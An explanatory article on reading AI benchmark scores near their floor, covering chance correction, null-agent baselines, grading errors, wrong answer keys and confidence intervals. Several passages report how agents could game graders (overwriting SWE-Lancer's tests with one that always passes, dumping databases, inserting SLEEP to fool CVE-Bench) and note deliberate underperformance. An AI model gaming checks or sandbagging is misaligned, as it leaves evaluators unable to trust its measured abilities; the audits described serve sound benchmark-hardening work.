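# How benchmark scores behave near their floor: validity, resolution and calibration at low performance

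## What a floor is and why low scores are hard to read

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its *items*) and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. If the items are very hard for the models, scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, where a small difference may or may not reflect a real difference in skill.

Take two models, A and B, and a hard benchmark of 200 items. A gets two items right and B gets six, so their scores are 1% and 3%. It is tempting to conclude that B is three times as good. But any of the following could have produced the gap:

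- B really is better at what the benchmark tests.
- B had a lucky run. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, and four items is a small margin.
- B guesses when it is stuck, while A leaves the answer blank. On multiple-choice items guessing alone earns points.
- The grading went wrong on a few items. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the expert-written test that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published as *Humanity's Last Exam*, and 16 of them had a wrong or unphysical reference answer. At that rate a 200-item benchmark would contain about 32 bad answers, and only four items separate A from B.
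- The scoring rule created the gap. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of financial tasks, has an extreme case from a task on credit risk. A DeepSeek model produced 200 outputs, and under a rule that looks for a named choice it scored 0. The rule that the benchmark actually uses for this task fills in "good", the most common correct answer, wherever it finds no choice. It did so for 199 of the 200 outputs, and the score became 66%.

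Some rules also reward more than correctness, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does by comparing a system's efficiency with that of human players, level by level.

### Several numbers that people call the floor

The *nominal floor* is the lowest score the scoring rule allows, usually 0%. The *chance score* is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% on items with four options and one right answer, and close to zero on items that ask for a number or a phrase. The *effective floor* is the score a system without the tested skill gets from the combined effects of guessing, shortcuts and grading errors.

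On the credit task, the nominal floor is 0, a coin flip between "good" and "bad" would score about 50%, and a program that answers "good" to everything scores 66%. A model therefore has to beat 66% before its score is evidence that it can judge credit. The audit compares three other models with that baseline. Hermes-3 answered every item and scored 34.5%, which is a real failure. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 47.5%, with 61.5% of its outputs classed as echoes (apparently text copied back from the prompt). EuroLLM-9B-Instruct came first with exactly 66%, even though 99.5% of its outputs were echoes and it had answered almost nothing.

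Scores can also fall below the chance score through bad luck alone. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares small language models on the public leaderboard of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on little text. On GlobalPIQA, a test of physical common sense, their scores in September 2026 ranged from 36.08 to 40.68, and the chance score is 37.5. The model that scored 36.08 is probably about as accurate as random guessing and scored lower by chance.

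Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses "reliability floor" in a different sense, to mean how consistently a model succeeds on easy tasks over repeated runs and close variants of the same question.

### The floor effect in psychological testing

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. If a psychologist gives an adult IQ test to a class of four-year-olds, nearly all of them will score at or near the lowest possible score, often 40. Some of the children know far more words than others, but the test has no items easy enough to show this. Psychologists call it a *floor effect* when scores crowd at the bottom of a scale and hide real differences between test-takers. They usually address it by giving young children a separate test with easier items, which spreads out the scores of the same class.

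Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, give the example of a 10-year-old with a raw score of 10 on a reasoning subtest. Children of that age average 24.31 with a standard deviation of 3.37, so this child is (10 − 24.31) / 3.37 = −4.25 standard deviations from the average. The published scale stops at three standard deviations below the average, where it assigns a score of 1, so the child gets a 1. By the same calculation, a child with a raw score of 14 would be about 3.1 standard deviations below the average and would also get a 1.

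In that case the raw scores still contain the information. Sansone and colleagues used raw scores to calculate how far each of 311 people with fragile X syndrome or autism was from the average. All of them had at least one subtest score on the floor. The new scores predicted results on other tests better than the published IQ scores did. But this method only works if the raw scores differ, and rescaling can't separate people who got almost nothing right. *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 40% and 48% of participants had raw scores of 0 or 1 on two subtests of a Wechsler intelligence test. A benchmark on which every model scores between 0% and 3% is much closer to this second situation, because there are so few correct answers to compare.

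A floor effect can also hide the result of an experiment. Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme for 252 Mexican-American preschoolers who were learning English. They used a standard model for data with a floor, the Tobit model. Each child has an underlying level *y\**, and the test reports

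*y* = *y\** if *y\** is above *l*, and *y* = *l* otherwise,

where *l* is the lowest score on the scale. Two children who both score *l* may have quite different values of *y\**.

On the test of spoken vocabulary, an ordinary regression that ignored the floor found no significant effect of the programme (an estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.21), while the Tobit model found a significant one (0.41, standard error 0.19). This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the estimate barely changed and became significant only because the standard error was slightly smaller. Zhu and Gonzalez's simulation is more persuasive. They generated data with a known effect and placed a growing share of the scores at the floor. The ordinary analysis underestimated the effect by 5% when 5% of scores were at the floor, and by 26% when 25% were. The Tobit model recovered the true effect each time,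 though the data suited its assumptions.

Zhu and Gonzalez say that there is no generally accepted definition of a floor effect, but some clinical fields use a rule of thumb that one exists when 15% or more of test-takers score at the lowest level.

### The same gap in ability at different heights

The IQ scale in the example cuts off sharply. Benchmark scores usually run out more gradually, and a simple model of test-taking shows how. In item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models each item separately, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ gets an item right is often

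P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply success rises with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this as their standard model of AI capability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

The table below is made up. It assumes 200 items that all have difficulty 0, with *a* = 1 and no guessing. In every row the stronger model is exactly one unit of ability ahead of the weaker one. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

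| Ability of the two models | Expected scores | Gap in percentage points | Gap in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 37.8% and 62.2% | 24.5 | 49 |
| −2.5 and −1.5 | 7.6% and 18.2% | 10.7 | 21 |
| −4.5 and −3.5 | 1.1% and 2.9% | 1.8 | 4 |
| −6.5 and −5.5 | 0.15% and 0.41% | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Models A and B from the opening are roughly the pair in the third row. If their scores reflected only skill, they would be as far apart in ability as two models that score 38% and 62%. A sensible reader would notice a gap between 38% and 62% but might well dismiss the one between A and B. For the pair in the last row, both models would score exactly zero in about a third of runs.

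The gap persists when measured as a ratio, since the stronger model's odds of success are about 2.7 times the weaker model's in every row. This is a reason to look at ratios as well as differences. But at the bottom the ratio depends on only a handful of correct answers, so one lucky guess or one error in the answer key changes it a great deal. Real benchmarks also mix items of different difficulty, which stretches the curve but still leaves it flat at the ends.

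A pattern like the one in the table appeared in ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker must work out each puzzle's hidden rule from a few examples. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists seven systems' scores on the first two versions as of May 14, 2025. The scores ranged from 17% to 56% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and the smaller o3-mini scored 34.5%, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The ranking also changed. Icecuber, a competition entry from 2020, came last of the seven on ARC-AGI-1 but ahead of o1-pro and Claude 3.7 on ARC-AGI-2.

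We cannot conclude from these scores that o3 and o3-mini were equally good at such puzzles, or that Icecuber had overtaken o1-pro. Based on experience, Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise or incidental pattern-matching. Scores soon rose well above that threshold. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, gives a best score of 68.8%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

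### Resolution and valid range

The *resolution* of a benchmark is the smallest true difference in ability that it can reliably detect at a given level. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The field's international vocabulary, maintained by a joint committee called the JCGM, defines resolution as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. According to a note in the entry, resolution can depend on noise and on the value of the quantity being measured, and both matter for benchmarks. The made-up benchmark shows a one-unit difference plainly in the middle of its scale but would often miss the same difference at the bottom, so a single figure for a benchmark's resolution would be misleading.

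The *valid range* is the span of ability or score over which a benchmark's results support the conclusions that people draw from them, and it depends on the conclusion. A score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system solved at least one task, but it is not enough to rank that system above one that scored 1%. Phan and colleagues likewise warn that small changes near zero accuracy are weak evidence of progress. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes that evaluators publish a card with each benchmark that begins with what a higher score is supposed to mean. Without that information, it is hard to say where the valid range starts.

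### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two unrelated properties, and both come up with hard benchmarks.

*Scale calibration* ties scores or item difficulties to known reference points. This is close to the meaning in metrology, where the JCGM describes two steps: relating an instrument's readings to known standards, then using that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement. A thermometer might be calibrated against ice water and boiling water, while the standards for a benchmark are often people. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 participants. They divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, so that scores on different sets would be comparable.

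*Confidence calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 50% confidence to each of its answers to a hundred questions, about fifty of those answers should be right.

A model's confidence calibration doesn't depend on whether the benchmark has been tested on people. A model that gives every answer 2% confidence and gets 2% of them right has perfect confidence calibration, even if nobody knows how hard the questions are for people. On a benchmark that has been carefully tested on people, a model may still be 95% sure of answers that are nearly all wrong.

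### "Cannot" and "does not"

People take a low score on a capability benchmark to mean that the model cannot do the task. On a safety test, a low score is usually the desired result. For example, an evaluator might put a model in 500 situations where it could deceive a user and count how often it does. People take a rate near zero to mean that the model does not deceive.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, its *propensities*. A low score alone does not show which of them is responsible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly on persuasion tasks. Someone who took this for a capability result would underestimate the system. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and credit a model with little tendency to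 deceive when it never deceives anyone in a safety test only because it is too weak to notice the opportunity.

Propensities also complicate the formula above. More ability never lowers the predicted chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the propensity falls within a band. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very risk-averse system takes the $10 and a very risk-seeking one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both get the item wrong. A low score on items like this could come from too much caution, too little caution, or an inability to work out the average payoffs.

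To limit that last possibility, they built their own test sets from easy questions, so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect propensity than a lack of capability. They also found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone.

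## What a system with no skill scores: guessing, trivial agents and grading errors

The expected score from random guessing is the easiest part of the effective floor to calculate. Evaluators usually have to measure the rest by scoring a system that plainly lacks the skill.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the items and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance score is *c*, its expected score is

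*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*,

and solving for *k* gives the usual correction for chance:

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A model that scores 40% on four-option items has a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. On ten-option items, the same 40% gives a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 33%. Pure guessing gives a corrected score of zero on average, regardless of the number of options, and a raw score below chance gives a negative corrected score.

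Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, corrected scores this way before averaging them across benchmarks in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard (2024). DataComp-LM (2024), a testbed for comparing training datasets, uses a similar measure called centered accuracy.

The formula assumes that a model either identifies the correct answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50% on average and has a corrected score of 33%, though it may never identify the correct answer without guessing. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of luck. Dividing by 0.75 makes every gap between two models' scores a third larger, including gaps due to luck.

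### The best of many prompts

The chance score is the average for random guessing, so a lucky guesser can beat it. A language model's score can change a lot with the wording of the prompt, so researchers often try several prompts on the same items and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that this result should be compared with the best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts.

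Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of *n* items right. If *t* guessers work independently, the probability that all of them get at most *k* right is *F*(*k*)^*t*. The expected score of the best one is therefore

(1/*n*) × Σ *k* × [*F*(*k*)^*t* − *F*(*k* − 1)^*t*], summed over *k* from 0 to *n*.

If a model guesses at random on 100 four-option items with each of ten prompts, its best score will average about 32%, compared with a chance score of 25%. Correcting that 32% for chance in the usual way would give an estimate that the model knows 9% of the answers. With 1,000 items, the best of the ten scores would average only about 27%.

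A random guesser has about a 7% chance of getting 32 or more of 100 four-option items right. The best of ten guessers reaches 32 about half the time, so a score of 32% is much weaker evidence of skill when it is the highest of ten results.

To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language tasks. They compressed the models to make the tasks harder and tried up to 200 prompts per task, each with one, two or four worked examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance score in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline. When they reanalysed other researchers' results, where the models mostly scored well above chance, only 3% to 10% of the results that beat chance fell short of the stronger baseline.

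They also tested how well each baseline predicts performance on new items. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task's items, then checked whether it beat chance on the remaining quarter, which it did 73% of the time. The ordinary baseline predicted this correctly in 82% of cases and the stronger one in 79%. But the stronger baseline gave fewer false positives, so a prompt that beat it was more likely to beat chance on new items than a prompt that beat the ordinary baseline.

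The calculation treats the guessers as independent, but ten prompts for the same model probably produce overlapping answers. The best of ten real prompts should therefore gain less from luck than the formula predicts, so the baseline may be a little too strict. A more practical problem is that readers often can't calculate the baseline. In a random sample of 20 conference papers on this kind of prompting, three said they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those said how many times it had used the evaluation items.

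### Leaving out part of the question

A model can beat random guessing without doing the intended task. For example, the correct option might be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the text of an image question might reveal the answer. Researchers measure this with a *partial-input baseline*, in which they remove information the model should need and test it on the rest.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the images from vision-language benchmarks. Gemini Pro still scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other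 images.

These results show how much of the score a model could get without the missing part, although they don't show that it relies on the same shortcut when it has the full question. The score without the missing part can replace the chance score in the correction. Suppose a model scores 45% on four-option items and 40% on the options alone. Its corrected score is 27% when the baseline is random guessing, but (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 8% when the baseline is its options-only score.

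### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as changing a booking or fixing a bug. There are usually no options to pick from, which suggests that an agent without the skill would score zero. Evaluators can check whether it does by running a *null agent*, a trivial system that does nothing, acts at random or always gives the same response.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten agent benchmarks and found that the floor was sometimes very high. One, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should turn these down, and the benchmark counts the task as a success if the database stays the same. An agent that returns empty responses never changes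 the database, so it passes all of these tasks. It scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Subtracting 38 from 35 doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent had no skill, because an agent that tries to help can fail an impossible task by making a change it shouldn't. If the GPT-4o agent failed every impossible task, it solved 35 of every 62 possible ones, or 56%. If it earned all its points on impossible tasks, it solved none of the possible ones. The total score doesn't show where the agent fell between these extremes, so evaluators would need to report scores for the two kinds of task separately.

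An agent can also pass some tasks by printing the entire database. This works on 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password. It could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

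Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers report the score of a trivial agent. As an example, they ran a do-nothing agent on BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and it scored 0%. This shows that BIRD gives no points for doing nothing, but an agent might still score by printing everything or tampering with the grader.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are hard to interpret even though its chance score is low. Of its 2,500 questions, 24% are multiple choice with five or more options. The rest ask for an exact answer, which a random guess would almost never match. Guessing on all the multiple-choice questions would earn at most 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% on average. Several models that Phan and colleagues tested for the benchmark's 2025 launch scored less than that.

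| Model | Accuracy | Helped to filter the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | 13.4% | No |

The main reason is how the questions were chosen. Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. They also encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding options, if a model had reached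 the right answer through bad reasoning.

This filter pushes later scores below chance only if models repeat their mistakes. A model that guesses afresh among five options each time would fail 80% of the questions on its first attempt, but would still get 20% of the surviving questions right on its second. So the filter tends to keep questions with a wrong option that models choose repeatedly. Grok 2 was not used in the filter and still scored 3.0%, which suggests that different models choose some of the same wrong options.

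The filter also explains why models score above zero on questions that they failed earlier. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions with exact answers. A model has an even chance of answering 200 of them and never gets the other 800 right. In the first run it gets about 100 right, and the organisers discard those. Of the 900 that remain, 100 are questions it has an even chance of answering. If the organisers test the same model again, it will get about 50 right, and its score on those 900 questions will rise from zero to 5.6%.

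The rise could be larger for a different model. The filter removes questions that were easy for the original models, but it can leave in questions that would be easy for a new model with different strengths. The new model may therefore have an advantage over the models used for filtering without being better overall.

Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise in how models produce answers, and they kept the questions that produced them rather than filter more aggressively. They also warn about small changes near zero and stress that the models' "true capability floor" on the benchmark remains an open question.

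HLE scores have since moved far from that region. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a highest score of 40.4% on the original questions, by Gemini 3 Pro on the text-only subset. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the current best is probably higher. The filter has little to do with a gain of one percentage point at 40%, but the first few scores in a trend line that goes back to launch are suspect.

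### Other causes of scores below chance

Bad luck can explain a score slightly below chance, as on GlobalPIQA, but a score far below chance needs another explanation. On 100 four-option items, for example, fewer than one in a thousand random guessers would get 10 or fewer right.

A model can score below chance when tempting wrong options mislead it, which can happen if it has only partial knowledge of the subject. Formatting problems can also push a score below chance. If a model guesses on four-option items and the grader can't read a fifth of its answers, its expected score is 0.8 × 25% = 20%. Formatting can lower a skilled model's score too. Zhu and colleagues point to graders for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, that look for the final answer after the word "Answer:". They also cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by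 5.3%.

Sometimes a score is low because the test has broken. In the part of OSWorld that tests agents on using Chrome, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark came out. This lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. A model may also underperform deliberately, for example if its instructions give it a reason to appear weak.

Reading a sample of the wrong answers is often the quickest way to tell these causes apart. Unreadable answers and broken websites are easy to spot, and if most of the wrong answers are the same option, that option is probably tempting or the answer key is wrong.

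### Grading errors near the floor

Grading errors can push a score up or down, but near the floor the two directions are very unequal. Suppose a model's true accuracy is *s*, the grader rejects a share *r* of correct answers, and it accepts a share *a* of wrong ones. The measured score is

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

If a model's true accuracy is 2%, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers lowers its score only to 1.8%. A grader that instead accepts 3% of wrong answers raises the score to 4.9%, more than double the true figure. Nearly all answers are wrong near the floor, so even a slightly lax grader can produce most of the score.

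Lax grading is common in agent benchmarks. One question in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, is how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model used as the grader marked the answer correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate that weaknesses in WebArena's grading raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. An error of that size would be modest for an agent that scores 60% but could account for the entire score of an agent that scores 3%.

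The same audit found a larger error in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5%.

### Wrong answer keys

By the formula above, wrong answer keys should have little effect on low scores if the errors fall at random. If 15% of the keys are wrong, for example, a model with a true accuracy of 4% will score about 3.4%. In a benchmark like HLE, however, the errors don't fall at random, because the filter that keeps hard questions also keeps questions with wrong keys.

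Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers, and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that models can solve and keeps the other 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad questions, many of which may be easy, because a correct answer will not match the key. Bad questions were 5% of the submissions and are now 21% of the benchmark.

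Human review can catch these errors, but HLE's reviewers did not have to check a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later ran audits and made corrections, and they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For a group of questions in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's objection was enough to count. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how auditors settle disagreements.

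Zhai and colleagues had experts check all 2,500 questions, with several models attempting each one as a further check. The experts passed 668 without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and another group of experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the reviewers could not settle them with the expertise and evidence available. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

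They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. "Revised questions" in the table means those where the question or the answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
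| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored close to the floor on the flawed questions, but got nearly half of them right once the questions were corrected. The corrections also changed the gaps between models, shrinking Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8.

Once corrected, the revised questions were easier than the benchmark as a whole for all four models, though only barely for Gemini 3 Pro. We would expect this if the filter had let in easy questions with wrong keys. But models also helped to flag suspicious questions and suggest corrections, so the repair process may have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. We can't separate the two explanations from the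 scores alone, so the gains are only a rough measure of the damage done by wrong keys.

Correcting for bad keys can also go too far. In their example for BIRD, Zhu and colleagues use an estimate that a fraction *e* = 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong, and adjust a measured score *p* to *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. This assumes that the grader's verdict is always wrong when the key is wrong. That may be roughly right for a strong system, which will often have written a correct query that failed to match a bad key, but it is implausible for a weak one, because its query and the key can both be wrong. The adjustment would give 11.65% to a system that got everything wrong, and it raises the BIRD score of T5-Base, an old and small model, from 6.3% to about 16%.

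### Answers that are hard to guess

The most direct way to lower the floor is to ask for answers that nobody could plausibly guess. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark developers and cite FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, as one example. Its answers are typically large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*, aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing most of the work needed to solve the problem.

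A guesser with a 1% chance of getting each problem right would average 0.5 correct answers on a 50-problem test. If each problem had four options, it would average 12.5. A model that solves three of 50 FrontierMath problems has therefore probably done some real mathematics. The same score on a four-option test would suggest that something had gone wrong.

Open answers are harder to grade, though. The grader has to accept equivalent forms of an answer, such as a fraction and its decimal or two versions of a formula, and being too strict or too generous brings back the errors described above. HLE therefore uses a language model, o3-mini, to compare answers. A guess-resistant format also doesn't protect against wrong answer keys. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest level, as part of an update that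 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

When Epoch AI launched that level in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Most of that rise must be real, because correcting answer keys can't explain so large a change. But the early scores came from a different set of problems with more errors. A model that solved one of the faulty problems in 2025 may have received no credit, so the 5% starting point is imprecise.

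## Telling a low score from sampling noise

Suppose a model solves 4 of a benchmark's 120 items, a score of 3.3%. It would probably get a slightly different score on another 120 items of the same kind, or on a second run through the same items. Evaluators usually want to know the model's *true rate*, the share it would solve over a very large number of such items and runs. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions.

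Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, and much of the later work on error bars for AI benchmarks starts from there. If a model solves *k* of *n* items, its score is *s* = *k*/*n* and the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary, is

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

The usual 95% interval for a score *s* is *s* ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error. For a score of 4 out of 120, the standard error is 1.64 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.1% to 6.5%.

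### Where the usual interval fails

If the model solves one item instead of four, the same formula gives an interval from −0.8% to 2.5%, though a rate can't be negative. If it solves none, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 120 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, has the same problem, because every resample of 120 failures contains only failures.

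Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the usual 95% interval misses the true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for this interval when samples are large. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four benchmark sizes, from 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

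That average covers the whole scale, and the problem is much worse near the floor. A model with a true rate of 1% will solve none of 120 items in 30% of runs, and the usual interval for each of those runs is 0% to 0%. Across all runs, the interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal-approximation formula for confidence intervals on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, but deliberately don't name a cutoff. Near the floor, the number of successes matters more than the number of items. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will solve none of 1,000 items in 37% of runs, so even a large benchmark can produce a zero-width interval.

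### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* keeps the idea of 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate *p* instead of from the score. It contains every *p* for which

|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With no successes, this gives an upper limit of 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 3.1% for 120 items.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate rate if a model with that rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of solving *k* items or fewer, or less than a 2.5% chance of solving *k* or more.

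A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the true rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the interval.

| Items solved out of 120 | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
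|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.10% | 0% to 3.03% | 0.02% to 3.00% |
| 1 | −0.79% to 2.46% | 0.15% to 4.57% | 0.02% to 4.56% | 0.20% to 4.52% |
| 4 | 0.12% to 6.55% | 1.30% to 8.26% | 0.92% to 8.31% | 1.36% to 8.25% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula. The Bayesian interval for zero successes starts at 0.02% only because it leaves out 2.5% of the distribution at each end. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals capture the true rate in about 97% of runs and the Clopper–Pearson interval in about 99%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, which is useful for an evaluator who needs a guaranteed limit.

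### The rule of three

After a score of zero, only the upper limit is in doubt, so it makes sense to put the whole 5% error on that side. The limit is then the rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of failing every item:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 120 items it gives 2.5%, compared with an exact figure of 2.47%. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table is higher, about 3.7/*n*, because it allows only 2.5% error on the upper side.

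A score of 0 out of 120 is compatible with a true success rate of 2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 items and no successes. These figures account only for sampling noise, not for a broken grader or a wrong answer key.

### Comparing 1 of 120 with 4 of 120

Suppose one model solves 1 of the 120 items and another solves 4. If both had the same true rate, each of the five successes would be about equally likely to belong to either model, like a coin toss. A split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, in either direction, would happen about 37% of the time. This is the p-value from *Fisher's exact test*, and it is well above the usual threshold of 5%. For models A and B from the start of the first section, which solved 2 and 6 of 200 items, the p-value is 28%.

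With 120 items each, the gap becomes significant at 0 against 6, or at 1 against 8.

Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is overly cautious in small samples, and that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model is better than the other. With the uniform prior for both models, there is an 89% probability that the model with four successes has the higher true rate. That is a good reason to pick that model if someone has to choose between the two now, but it is weak evidence for a published claim of progress.

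### How many items it takes

The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Evaluators often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If two models have true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each takes its own random set of items, the number of items each needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Distinguishing a score of 1% from 3% takes 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 770 items per model. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Miller suggests at least 1,000 items for new benchmarks, based on an example of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

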